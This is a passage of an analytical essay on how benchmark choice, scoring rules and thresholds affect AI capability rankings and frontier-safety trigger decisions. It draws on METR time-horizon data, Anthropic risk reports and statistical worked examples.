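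*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer models may be less sensitive to wording. The researchers offered models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and recorded the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. Across 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the format of the question generally affected the switching point less in later generations. The researchers then tried dozens of rewordings on four recent models. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens, depending on whether it saw all the choices together or one at a time. The study's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures show that it was the least stable.

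Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are steadier because they calculate the gamble's average value, which has only one answer. In some realistic stories where it was unclear which rule to follow, the wording mattered again. If they are right, rewording a capability question with a single right answer may affect current models less than it did older ones. The study did not test that, and it doesn't address the wording of instructions to graders.

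In their results, the ranking of Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 also reversed, possibly by chance. Opus 5 was more cautious when the tokens were the model's own, switching at 9.1 tokens while Kimi K3 switched at 9.6. When the tokens belonged to a human, Kimi K3 was more cautious, switching at 7.8 tokens while Opus 5 switched at 8.0, but the margins of error for those two figures overlap.

### Why large leads usually survive

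The same research contains strong evidence that rankings often agree. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, 14 of the 15 tests had an average tau of at least 0.65 with other tests in the same field. At the highest value, 0.79, about one pair of models in ten changes order. The exception was AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with only 30 questions. One more correct answer raises a score by more than three percentage points, so chance could explain much of the disagreement.

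Such agreement is what one would expect if most tests partly measure a common factor, a general ability that raises scores on many kinds of task. A simple model shows why a common factor protects large leads. Suppose Model A has d points more general ability than Model B. Each model's score on a particular test also differs from its general ability by a random amount with a standard deviation of s. If these amounts are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that B beats A on a given test is

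Φ(−d / (s√2)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If s is 2 points, a lead of 1 point reverses on 36% of tests, while a lead of 6 points reverses on about 2%.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity evaluations in its system card, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a test based on the Firefox browser, so replacing one of these tests with another would rarely change which of the two models came first.

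The average agreement that Qian and colleagues found is probably higher than it would be among leading models. Their models ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and almost any test will separate the smallest from the largest. Frontier models released within a few months of each other are much closer in capability. Developers also need to know the order of models near a threshold, and an average over all pairs is little help with that.

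The assumption that departures are independent and random fails when a developer concentrates on one field, because the training then raises scores on a whole group of tests. In Qian and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B led the much larger Llama-3.1-70B by 28 points on the mathematics tests, with an average of 58.4% to 30.1%, but trailed it on the general reasoning tests (78.3% to 79.8%) and the knowledge tests (56.3% to 60.9%). A large lead is much more likely to hold when the tests cover the same field.

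### A large lead on one test and a small one on another

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains results that bear more directly on a safety threshold. They concern how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, the kind of ability covered by its thresholds for automated research. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, gives the following scores:

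| Model | Test of substituting for researchers |
|---|---|
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |

Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It leads Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on the researcher test but by only 1.5 points on the AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability. The 1.5-point lead is equivalent to about a month of progress, according to thezvi.

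Model 2 is ahead of Mythos 5 on both the researcher test and the index, but by different margins. A rule that depends on whether a new model is "significantly more capable" could therefore give different results depending on which measure is used. thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a broad set of general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. If so, the researcher test is better evidence about automated research, and the index about general usefulness.

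The order of the two Mythos models is more surprising, because Mythos Preview came out earlier but scored 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is the more capable model overall, this is a ranking reversal on a test close to a real threshold. Anthropic describes another internal model, Model 1, as broadly similar to both, which suggests the two Mythos models are similar to each other.

A gap of 4.5 points could easily arise by chance. If scores are around 50% and each model gets separate, independent tasks, a test needs about 1,000 tasks per model for that gap to exceed two standard errors, a common standard for ruling out chance. A gap of 12.5 points requires only about 130 tasks per model. Testing both models on the same tasks usually lowers these numbers, but the order of the Mythos models remains much less certain than Model 2's lead.

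### Time horizons and the required success rate

METR's measurements show that a model's rank can also depend on how reliable it has to be. METR gives models software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons measure how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model takes to do it.

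METR fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a long 50% horizon but a low β succeeds at some very long tasks and fails at some fairly short ones, so it may have a shorter 80% horizon than a weaker but steadier rival.

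Claude Opus 4.5's ranking appeared to depend on whether models were compared by their 50% or 80% time horizons. According to METR's announcement, quoted in the online discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks, Opus 4.5 moved just ahead at 80% too, with a horizon of 42 minutes against 41 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

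METR's later results contain a bigger reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5 hours 50 minutes. At 80%, Gemini has the longer horizon, at 1 hour 30 minutes compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. According to METR's formula, the two models have the same success rate, about 74%, on tasks of slightly more than two hours. Opus 4.6 would therefore rank higher under a threshold that required a success rate below 74%, and Gemini would rank higher under one that required more.

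The appropriate success rate depends on the threat. A hacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed may only need a model that succeeds half the time, but one who gets a single chance needs a more reliable model. Policies that describe an ability without mentioning reliability leave the tester to choose the success rate.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives reason to doubt that the reversal at 80% is real, because it may depend on a few failures at easy tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at very easy tasks, which made its fitted curve flatter. When the researcher, Alexander Barry, changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, which would put it ahead of Gemini's published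 figure.

Barry also tried a version of the formula in which all models share one β. Under this assumption, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two rankings cannot differ. This version best predicted results on tasks Barry had left out when fitting the curves. This suggests that estimating β separately for each model adds more noise than information, though it does not prove that all models have the same β.

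### How much the mix of tasks matters

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty about time horizons. METR has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions. The original estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical commentary, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet was obviously the better model.

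Part of the difficulty is that few tasks are of the length that separates the leading models. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay in 2025. One participant in the discussion of Opus 4.5 noted that most tasks between two and four hours were about cybersecurity. Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks in that range but about half of those between 4 and 16 hours, so its weakness in cybersecurity may have looked like difficulty with tasks of that length.

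Removing a small number of tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to GPT-5.2's 6 hours 34 minutes on the full set. Most other models' 50% horizons change by only 5 to 10%. METR attributes almost all of Opus 4.6's drop to a few public tasks that involve optimising something, such as a program's speed. Opus 4.6 did far better on these tasks than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR believes the high scores are legitimate.

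If METR is right, Opus 4.6 is exceptionally good at optimisation, and its lead depends on how many optimisation tasks the test contains. The public tasks should probably count towards a threshold about automating AI research, where much of the work is optimisation, but it's less clear that they should have so much influence on a threshold about general autonomy.

The scoring rule can also affect rankings. METR's *Notes* describe a test in which software maintainers reviewed code changes written by recent AI agents. All the changes had passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used automated test of programming ability, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Stricter scoring like this lowers every model's result, but it reverses a ranking only if some models lose much more than others.

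In January, a main author on METR's original time-horizon paper wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026). The author still stands by the core results. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the preceding nine months, far more than an uncertainty of a factor of two could account for, but that uncertainty can easily be larger than the difference between two models released a few weeks apart. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they can't be used to rank models beyond that point.

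Sometimes two tests give different results because they were run on different versions of a model. Alexander Barry has pointed out that METR and the UK's AI Security Institute got their first results for Mythos Preview from an early version, which seems to have been notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anyone who compares those results with later tests of the launched version may mistake an improvement in the model for an effect of the test.

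### Which reversals better elicitation removes

If a tester tries several reasonable prompts, tools and budgets and keeps each model's best result, reversals caused by a poor prompt or a missing tool should mostly disappear. This requires a similar effort for every model. METR does this by choosing suitable tools for each model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. A developer comparing its own model with a rival's may find it harder to make equal effort, because it knows much better how to get good results from its own.

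Allowing more attempts can remove some ranking reversals that depend on the required success rate. If an attacker can recognise success and each try is independent, two tries at 55% give about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.8). With two such tries, Opus 4.6 would outrank Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80% as well, because Opus is ahead at 55%. But tries at the same task are often not independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where extra attempts help.

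Training every model on the task before testing it is a much stronger form of elicitation. In 2025, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that model rankings on different benchmarks agreed far more after such training. This suggests that many reversals occur because some models have already had more practice at a particular kind of task, and training removes much of that advantage.

Whether testers should rank models before or after such training depends on who might misuse them. Someone who has obtained a copy of a model can train it further, so the danger depends partly on what the model could do after training. A user who can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers usually cannot train it. For that user, a difference in how much training models have already had on a task is a real difference in what they can do.

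Elicitation doesn't help with reversals that arise after a model has answered. If two versions of a grader's instructions rank the same answers differently, better prompts for the tested models won't settle which version is right. Testers can reduce this problem by having people check a sample of grades or by combining verdicts from several versions of the instructions. Formatting problems like those in document parsing are easier to solve, because testers can tell the models which layout to use or choose a scoring method that ignores layout.

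Chance still affects rankings when a test has only a few relevant tasks, even if the prompts are better. Differences in ability can also change rankings between task variants, even after thorough elicitation. If one model is better at finding flaws in software and another at turning those flaws into working attacks, their order will depend on how many tasks of each kind the test contains. To choose the mix, a tester has to decide which skill an attacker would need more.

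## When a change in ranking changes the trigger decision

The argument from unstable rankings does not hold for every level threshold, because the trigger decision depends on how far one model's score is from a fixed cut-off. A harder test can push a model below the cut-off without changing the models' ranking.

### What a test score consists of

Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100 on several task variants. The score of model m on variant v has four parts:

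score = a(m) + b(v) + c(m,v) + e.

Here a(m) is the model's average score over all the variants the developer could reasonably have used. The variant's difficulty, b(v), raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The interaction, c(m,v), is the further amount by which this variant raises or lowers this model's score, for example because the model's developer trained it with the same tools the variant uses. The term e is chance, such as a lucky answer on one run.

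A tester ranks two models on the same variant by subtracting one score from the other. The variant's difficulty affects both scores equally, so it cancels out. When the tester compares one model with a cut-off, they subtract a fixed number from its score, so the difficulty remains. Difficulty can therefore change only verdicts, while interaction and chance can also change rankings.

Educational researchers distinguish two kinds of error for this reason. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* calls the error in comparing two schools "relative" and the error in comparing one school with a set standard "absolute". Absolute error includes all the relative error plus the effects of generally hard questions or strict raters, as *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* explains for creativity tests. Because absolute error is never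 smaller than relative error, a set of tests may be good enough for ranking models but not for a trigger decision.

Interactions are often large in tests of AI. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models on 107 medical tasks in five harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The harness and its interaction with the model explained about a quarter of the variation in scores. One model, Gemma4-26B, correctly answered 49% of questions about long patient histories in the ZeroClaw harness and 77% in OpenAI's Codex. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) found that interactions accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation on alignment benchmarks, though it tested only three small models.

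Chance differences between repeated runs may matter much less. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeating the same test explained only 0.6% of the variation in a comparison of models, although about a quarter of the variation had no identified cause. The example below leaves chance out, which is reasonable for a long test, but a test with few tasks adds its own error.

### Two models well above the cut-off

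Suppose the cut-off is 50 and all variants are, for now, equally difficult. One model averages 60 and another averages 64. The interaction between model and variant is drawn independently for each pair from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points.

The reversal formula from the previous section, Φ(−4 / (8√2)), gives the 60-point model a 36% chance of beating the 64-point model on a single variant. A developer that ran only one variant would have little evidence about which model was better.

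The trigger decision is much more stable than the ranking. On a single variant, the 60-point model scores below the cut-off of 50 about 11% of the time, and the 64-point model about 4%. Only about one ranking reversal in ten puts the two models on opposite sides of the cut-off. In nearly all the others, both models score above it and need the same safeguards.

Averaging scores over k variants reduces the standard deviation to 8/√k, which is 4 points for four variants. The 60-point model's mean then falls below 50 in only 0.6% of draws, but the two models still swap ranks in 24%. The developer can therefore be almost certain that both models need safeguards without knowing which is more capable.

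In general, if s is the standard deviation of the interaction, the two risks are

chance of a wrong verdict = Φ(−(distance from the cut-off) × √k / s)

chance of a reversal = Φ(−(gap between the models) × √k / (s√2)).

The formula for a wrong verdict does not include the gap between the models. Two models can be arbitrarily close, and so swap ranks on nearly half of all variants, without either verdict becoming less certain.

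### A model close to the cut-off

A model that averages 46 should fall below the cut-off of 50, but it scores 50 or more on 31% of individual variants. The table compares it with the two stronger models. The last column gives the chance that two teams reach opposite verdicts on the 46-point model if each picks its own variants at random.

| Variants averaged | 60-point model reads below 50 | 60- and 64-point models swap places | 46-point model reads 50 or more | Two teams disagree about the 46-point model |
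|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 36% | 31% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 24% | 16% | 27% |
| 16 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 2% | 4% |

The last column measures the relevant kind of arbitrariness, because both teams are competent and differ only in their choice of tests. If a model passes on a share p of the possible tests, two random choices of test give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). Li and colleagues use almost the same formula for their "compliance flip rate", the share of pairs of test settings that give different pass/fail results.

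By this measure, the argument is right about the 46-point model and wrong about the 60-point model. With four variants each, the teams would disagree about the 60-point model only about 1% of the time. The 46-point model's problem is unrelated to its rank. Reversals among other models are relevant only as a warning that a single variant could give the wrong result for the 46-point model too.

Using more variants reduces the risk of a wrong verdict, but the number needed rises steeply near the cut-off. Keeping that risk to 5% takes 2 variants for a model 10 points from the cut-off, 11 for one 4 points away and 174 for one 1 point away. If a model is exactly at the cut-off of 50, two teams disagree half the time however many variants they use. Any cut-off has this problem. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* describes it for exams with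 a pass mark of 70%, where a student who has mastered 90% of the material will almost certainly pass, but one who has mastered 72% could fail through bad luck.

Developers already account for some of this. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, a model far from a threshold can score modestly higher than its predecessor without needing an in-depth assessment, because even a large measurement error would not put it near the threshold. But close to a threshold, a small benchmark improvement could represent real progress towards a dangerous capability.

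Adding questions to an existing variant is no substitute for adding variants. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that AI graders had given to AI systems' answers. A grader that favours one system's style will favour it on the thousandth question as much as on the first, so more questions cannot average the preference away. With a single grader, however many questions there are, reliability cannot exceed

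variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of the system–grader interaction).

Reliability here runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Anand estimated the limit at 0.60 for a panel of nine graders and 0.80 for the six current ones among them. The grading method mattered even more, with the limit rising to 0.99 when graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately. Such choices work for ranking models, but they do not show whether either model has reached a fixed level.

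### The same ranking with a different verdict

Suppose the developer replaces one variant with another on which every model scores 6 points lower. A model that scored 53 drops to 47, below the cut-off. The models at 64, 60 and 46 drop to 58, 54 and 40. The ranking stays the same, so Kendall's tau is 1 and a study of rank agreement would show no problem.

If variants differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 6 points, the total standard deviation of a single score rises from 8 to 10, because √(8² + 6²) = 10. The 46-point model then scores 50 or more on 34% of single variants, and its mean score is 50 or more on 21% of sets of four variants and 5% of sets of sixteen. The reversal rates do not change, because all the models face the same variants.

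A developer that notices a change in difficulty can correct for it fairly easily by running several older models on both versions and moving the cut-off by the average change in their scores. This fails if the new version also changes the gaps between models' scores, because then no single correction is right for all of them.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a case in which the distances between models changed but their ranking barely did. Zhu measured how quickly AI was becoming cheaper at a constant level of quality, using a quality scale built from 64 benchmarks. Ten of these connected older models to newer ones. Six of the ten showed signs that some models might have trained on the questions, so Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six. The rankings of 496 models on the two scales had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 means identical.

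Yet the estimated annual fall in prices slowed from about 59% to about 32%, a change of 0.51 on a logarithmic scale. A method that corrects for errors in measured quality gave a change of 0.40. The method Zhu had chosen before seeing the results gave 0.17, with a margin of error that included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The price estimate moved because it depends on how much more buyers pay for each step up the quality scale, and removing the six benchmarks roughly halved that amount. Adding the same number of points to every model's quality would not have affected the estimate, so this is a different problem from a uniformly harder test. But a cut-off is also sensitive to the distances between scores. If a new variant moves every score halfway towards 44, models at 46, 53, 60 and 64 move to 45, 48.5, 52 and 54. The order stays the same, but the 53-point model again drops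 below 50.

Zhu's result shows that a developer cannot defend a cut-off by pointing out that its tests rank models consistently. The result concerns prices, so it cannot show how often changing benchmarks would alter a trigger decision.

### When only the top place matters

Consistent rankings can also be misleading for comparison thresholds, which depend on whether a new model is more capable than the best one so far. Those two models may be very close even if the ranking as a whole is stable.

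In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern with prompts instead of models. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests and ranked them on five random samples of questions. With samples of 200 mathematics questions, the prompt rankings for a small model called Phi had an average correlation of 0.91, but only 20% of pairs of samples had the same best prompt. For another model, Mistral, doubling the samples from 100 to 200 questions raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.88, while the share of pairs with the same best prompt fell from 60% to 20%. These percentages are rough because five samples give only ten pairs to compare.

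The correlation stays high because poor prompts reliably rank near the bottom, as very small models do in a ranking of models. But any of several good prompts may rank first.

The finding also matters for elicitation, because testers often try several prompts and keep the best. Two testers may well choose different prompts, but if the leading prompts are almost equally good, the model's score will hardly change. If that score is far from the threshold, the choice of prompt will not affect whether the model crosses it.

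### Missed triggers and false triggers

A developer can make two kinds of mistake at a level threshold. A missed trigger occurs when the developer judges a model to be below the threshold but its true ability is at or above it. A false trigger occurs when the developer judges that a model has crossed the threshold when it has not. If the true danger level is 50, the model with a true ability of 46 that scores 51 produces a false trigger, and the model with a true ability of 53 that scores 47 produces a missed one.

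A false trigger can do harm beyond the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Gekker, Segal and colleagues point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) that overly strict tests could make people lose trust in testing and ignore a warning when the danger is real. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may prefer to examine too many models, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That reasoning is most persuasive when a false trigger leads only to more testing, and weaker when it would halt development.

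If a developer can put even rough numbers on the two costs, it can work out how cautious to be. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard rule for approving a manufacturing process that might fail. Applied to AI, it tells a developer to add safeguards when

probability that the model is dangerous > cost of a false trigger / (cost of a false trigger + cost of a missed trigger).

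If missing a trigger is nine times as bad as triggering unnecessarily, the developer should act once the probability that the model has reached the danger level exceeds 10%. Suppose the developer has averaged the model's scores on four variants and knows nothing else about it. A mean score of 45 leaves slightly more than a 10% chance that the true average is at or above the danger level of 50, so the developer should set its trigger at about 45, a safety margin of 5 points. The margin would be about 10 points with one variant and about 2.5 with sixteen.

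The margin also depends on how much worse a missed trigger is than a false one, which is very hard to estimate. If a missed trigger is 99 times as bad, the developer should act when the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 1%, and the margin for four variants grows from about 5 points to about 9.

A safety margin reduces missed triggers but causes more false ones. The table shows this for a dangerous model that averages 52 and a safe one that averages 46.

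| Variants averaged | Trigger set at | Missed trigger for the 52-point model | False trigger for the 46-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 45 | 4% | 60% |
| 16 | 50 | 16% | 2% |
| 16 | 47.5 | 1% | 23% |

With four variants, lowering the trigger to 45 nearly eliminates missed triggers for the 52-point model, but the developer then puts safeguards on the 46-point model more than half the time. Using more variants can reduce both errors. Sixteen variants with a trigger at 47.5 produce fewer missed triggers and far fewer false ones than four variants with a trigger at 45.

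Even with a margin, some cases are still borderline. With the trigger at 45, two teams using different variants could classify a model that averages about 45 differently, just as they could a 50-point model before. But the consequences are milder, because a 46-point model wrongly placed below the trigger is still short of the danger level. The disagreements now mostly concern whether to add safeguards early, and much less often whether a dangerous model goes without them.

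The margin may also need to cover errors unrelated to the choice of variants. Users often find better ways to get results from a model in the months after its release, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for this. A developer also needs tests that can show whether a model is within the margin, so Gekker and colleagues advise including tasks somewhat easier than the threshold as well as tasks at the critical level.

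### Tests near their ceiling

A test becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. Zhu models the relation between ability and score with a standard S-shaped curve. In a simple version,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

On a test with a difficulty of 0, a model whose ability rises from 0 to 1 improves its score from 50% to 73%. The same gain in ability from 3 to 4 raises the score only from 95% to 98%. If the test has 100 independent questions, the 23-point rise is about 3.5 times its standard error and almost certainly real, while the 3-point rise is about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

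Reversals are therefore common among models near a test's ceiling, but they are weak evidence of which model is more capable. They also do not affect a cut-off of 50, which all these models have clearly passed. They become a problem when the dangerous ability is beyond anything on the test. A model that scores 98% can do nearly everything on the test and might also be able to do the harder task, so a developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger.

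When models score near a test's maximum, the test understates how much a new model differs from a reference model. If the reference model scores 95% and the new model 98%, they look about equally capable, and the developer may apply the reference model's safety finding to the new model. On a harder test, the same difference in ability could have separated them by 23 points.

Whether a test has reached its ceiling depends on the definition used. When Zhu widened the definition of "near the maximum" from 2 percentage points to 10, the number of benchmarks counted as saturated rose from one to six. The scale measured the most capable models most precisely, with a typical error less than half that of the weakest models, because people had tested them on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected the opposite, because the most capable models were closest to the ceilings. A few saturated tests need not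 be a problem if the developer also has harder ones.

But switching to harder tests brings back the problem of difficulty. A cut-off of 50 on the old test may correspond to 30 on the new one, and the developer has to work out the new figure before it can decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Gekker and colleagues recommend estimating how long a set of tests will remain useful. A developer that does so can run the old and new tests side by side while both still distinguish between models.

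### Variants that developers choose

The percentages in the worked example are calculated as if the developer drew its variants at random from the reasonable ones. In practice, developers choose their variants, often for good reasons such as cost, familiarity or resemblance to a real attack. This is a serious objection to the calculation, and especially to the claim that averaging makes the verdict safe.

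*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates errors that averaging reduces from those it does not. The effects of interchangeable variants, such as several wordings of the same question, tend to cancel out. The effect of a deliberate choice, such as the scoring method, stays in the average until the tester tries other choices. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of AI grader accounted for 44% of the variation in ratings, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. A developer that averaged many wordings under one grader would have reduced only the smaller of these two sources of error.

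To include this problem in the worked example, suppose half the variance of the interaction comes from something that all the chosen variants share, such as one set of tools that happens to suit the model. The standard deviation of the mean is then 8 × √(0.5 + 0.5/k) instead of 8/√k. The chance that the 46-point model's mean is 50 or more rises from 16% to 26% with four variants, and from 2% to 25% with sixteen. Even with an unlimited number of variants, it would be 24%. The 60-point model is less affected, and its four-variant mean falls below 50 in about 6% of cases. Verdicts are still more reliable for models further from the cut-off, but adding similar variants makes them only slightly more reliable.

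The results are worse if a developer chooses among variants after seeing the scores. The 60-point model scores below 50 on at least one of four independent variants 36% of the time, while its mean score across the four is below 50 only 0.6% of the time. A developer that reported only the lowest score could often present a clearly dangerous model as safe. This doesn't require dishonesty, because a team can have a similar effect by adjusting a test while the results are alarming and stopping when they are reassuring. Li and colleagues could produce all six possible orders of their three models on XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, by changing the test settings.

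Using the highest score creates the opposite risk, because the 46-point model reaches 50 on at least one of four variants 77% of the time. Whether these are false triggers depends on why the scores differ. If the variants contain different questions, the highest score may only reflect questions that happened to suit the model, and the average is the better guide. If the variants differ in tools or prompts, an attacker could use whichever works best, so the highest score may be closer to the true danger. The average over variants, used in this example as the model's true ability, would then be too low.

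If a developer's policy named one exact test and set the threshold at a score of 50 on it, every competent team would reach the same verdict, apart from chance. But the verdict might not hold for the wider ability that the test is supposed to represent. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) separates these two questions for short science answers marked against ten-point checklists. It estimates that even with perfect marking, 15% to 25% of the pass/fail results, depending on the pass mark, would differ from the result on the full range of points that the checklist could have covered. Whether a model that scores below the threshold is safe therefore depends on how well the test's tasks represent the rest.

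## Ways of combining many tests into one verdict

Averaging a model's scores makes sense when the tests are variants that measure the same ability. But most evaluation suites also test different abilities, such as finding a flaw in a program and moving unnoticed through a network. If a model does well at one and badly at the other, both results may be correct, but their average describes neither ability. The developer still needs a single answer on whether the model has crossed the threshold, so it needs a rule for combining the scores, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite answers from the same scores.

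### Eight rules and three models

Five common rules combine a model's own scores into one verdict. The table defines them for a cut-off of 60 on every test.

| Rule | A model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| Average | The sum of its scores, divided by the number of tests, is at least 60 |
| Median | Its middle score is at least 60 (with an even number of tests, the mean of the two middle scores) |
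| Any test | Its highest score is at least 60 |
| Most tests | It scores at least 60 on more than half of the tests |
| Every test | Its lowest score is at least 60 |

The other three rules use the results of several models. Rank-based voting treats each test's ranking of the models as a vote and combines the rankings, ignoring the scores. Dominance ranks one model above another only if the first scores at least as well on every test and better on at least one. An estimated common scale uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty from all the results together.

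Suppose three models take three tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Median | Tests at 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 45 | 61.7 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 61 | 62 | 40 | 54.3 | 61 | 2 |
| C | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 0 |

Only A crosses the threshold if scores are averaged, and only B does if a model must cross it on most tests. Both A and B cross if any one test is enough, and no model does if every test is required. The median gives the same verdict as "most tests", as it always does when the number of tests is odd. The ranking also depends on the rule, since A has the highest average, B the highest median and C the highest minimum score. A developer could therefore put any of the three models first by choosing the rule, without changing any test results.

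"Any test" is the most cautious of the five rules, because a model needs at least one score of 60 or higher to cross the threshold under any of the others. "Every test" is the least cautious. If a developer adds a test to the suite, the new score can move a model across the threshold but not back under "any test", and the reverse is true under "every test". An extra test can change an average in either direction.

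The average is the only one of the five that always lets a very high score make up for low ones. Model A is 30 points above the cut-off on one test and a total of 25 points below it on the other two, so its average is above the cut-off. This assumes that a point is worth the same on every test and at every score level. If the developer changed the scale of Test 1 so that each point above 60 counted for half, A's 90 would become 75 and its average would fall to 56.7, below the cut-off, even though the model had not changed. "Any test", "most tests" and "every test" would still give the same verdicts, because they depend only on which side of 60 each score lies.

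Results from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, contain a similar conflict. The firm ran three tests of programming agents. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 56% to 37% on Terminal-Bench v4.0 and by 62% to 54% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, but lost by 68% to 72% on DeepSWE. Astra has the better average, median and lowest score, and leads by seven points on the firm's Coding Agent Index. But Sol has the highest single score, so if scoring 70% on any test were enough to cross the threshold, only Sol would cross it.

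Neither of those models dominates the other, which is usual when models are close. If two equally good models took ten unrelated tests, the chance that a given one would win all ten is about one in a thousand. When one model does dominate another, that is strong evidence that a safety finding for the stronger model also applies to the weaker one. If a reference model is below the threshold and a new model scores no higher on any test, the new model is also below the threshold under all five rules in the first table. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 is a weaker claim, because Opus 5 could still score higher on particular tests.

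### Voting and Arrow's theorem

Rank-based voting avoids the problem of unequal scales, since it needs only the order of the models on each test. In the example, the three tests rank the models as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | B | C |
| Test 2 | B | C | A |
| Test 3 | C | A | B |

Comparing each pair of models by majority vote across tests can fail to identify a most capable model. With three tests, A can beat B on two, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two.

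A points system always produces a result, but adding another model can change how A and B rank against each other even when their own scores stay the same. If a model earns one point for each rival it beats on each test, all three models finish with 3 points. Had the developer tested only A and B, A would have won by 2 points to 1. Adding a fourth model that scores 58 on every test would put B ahead of A by 5 points to 4.

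The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. Arrow considered rules that take several rankings and return one overall ranking, and set four conditions:

1. The rule must return a ranking without circles, whatever the individual rankings are.
2. If every test puts one model above another, the overall ranking must do so too.
3. The order of two models must depend only on how the tests order those two.
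4. No single test may always dictate the result.

With three or more models, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting can rank models in a circle, and the points system can let other models affect how two models rank against each other. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) classifies the theorem as a trade-off result, because anyone designing a voting rule must give up at least one desirable property.

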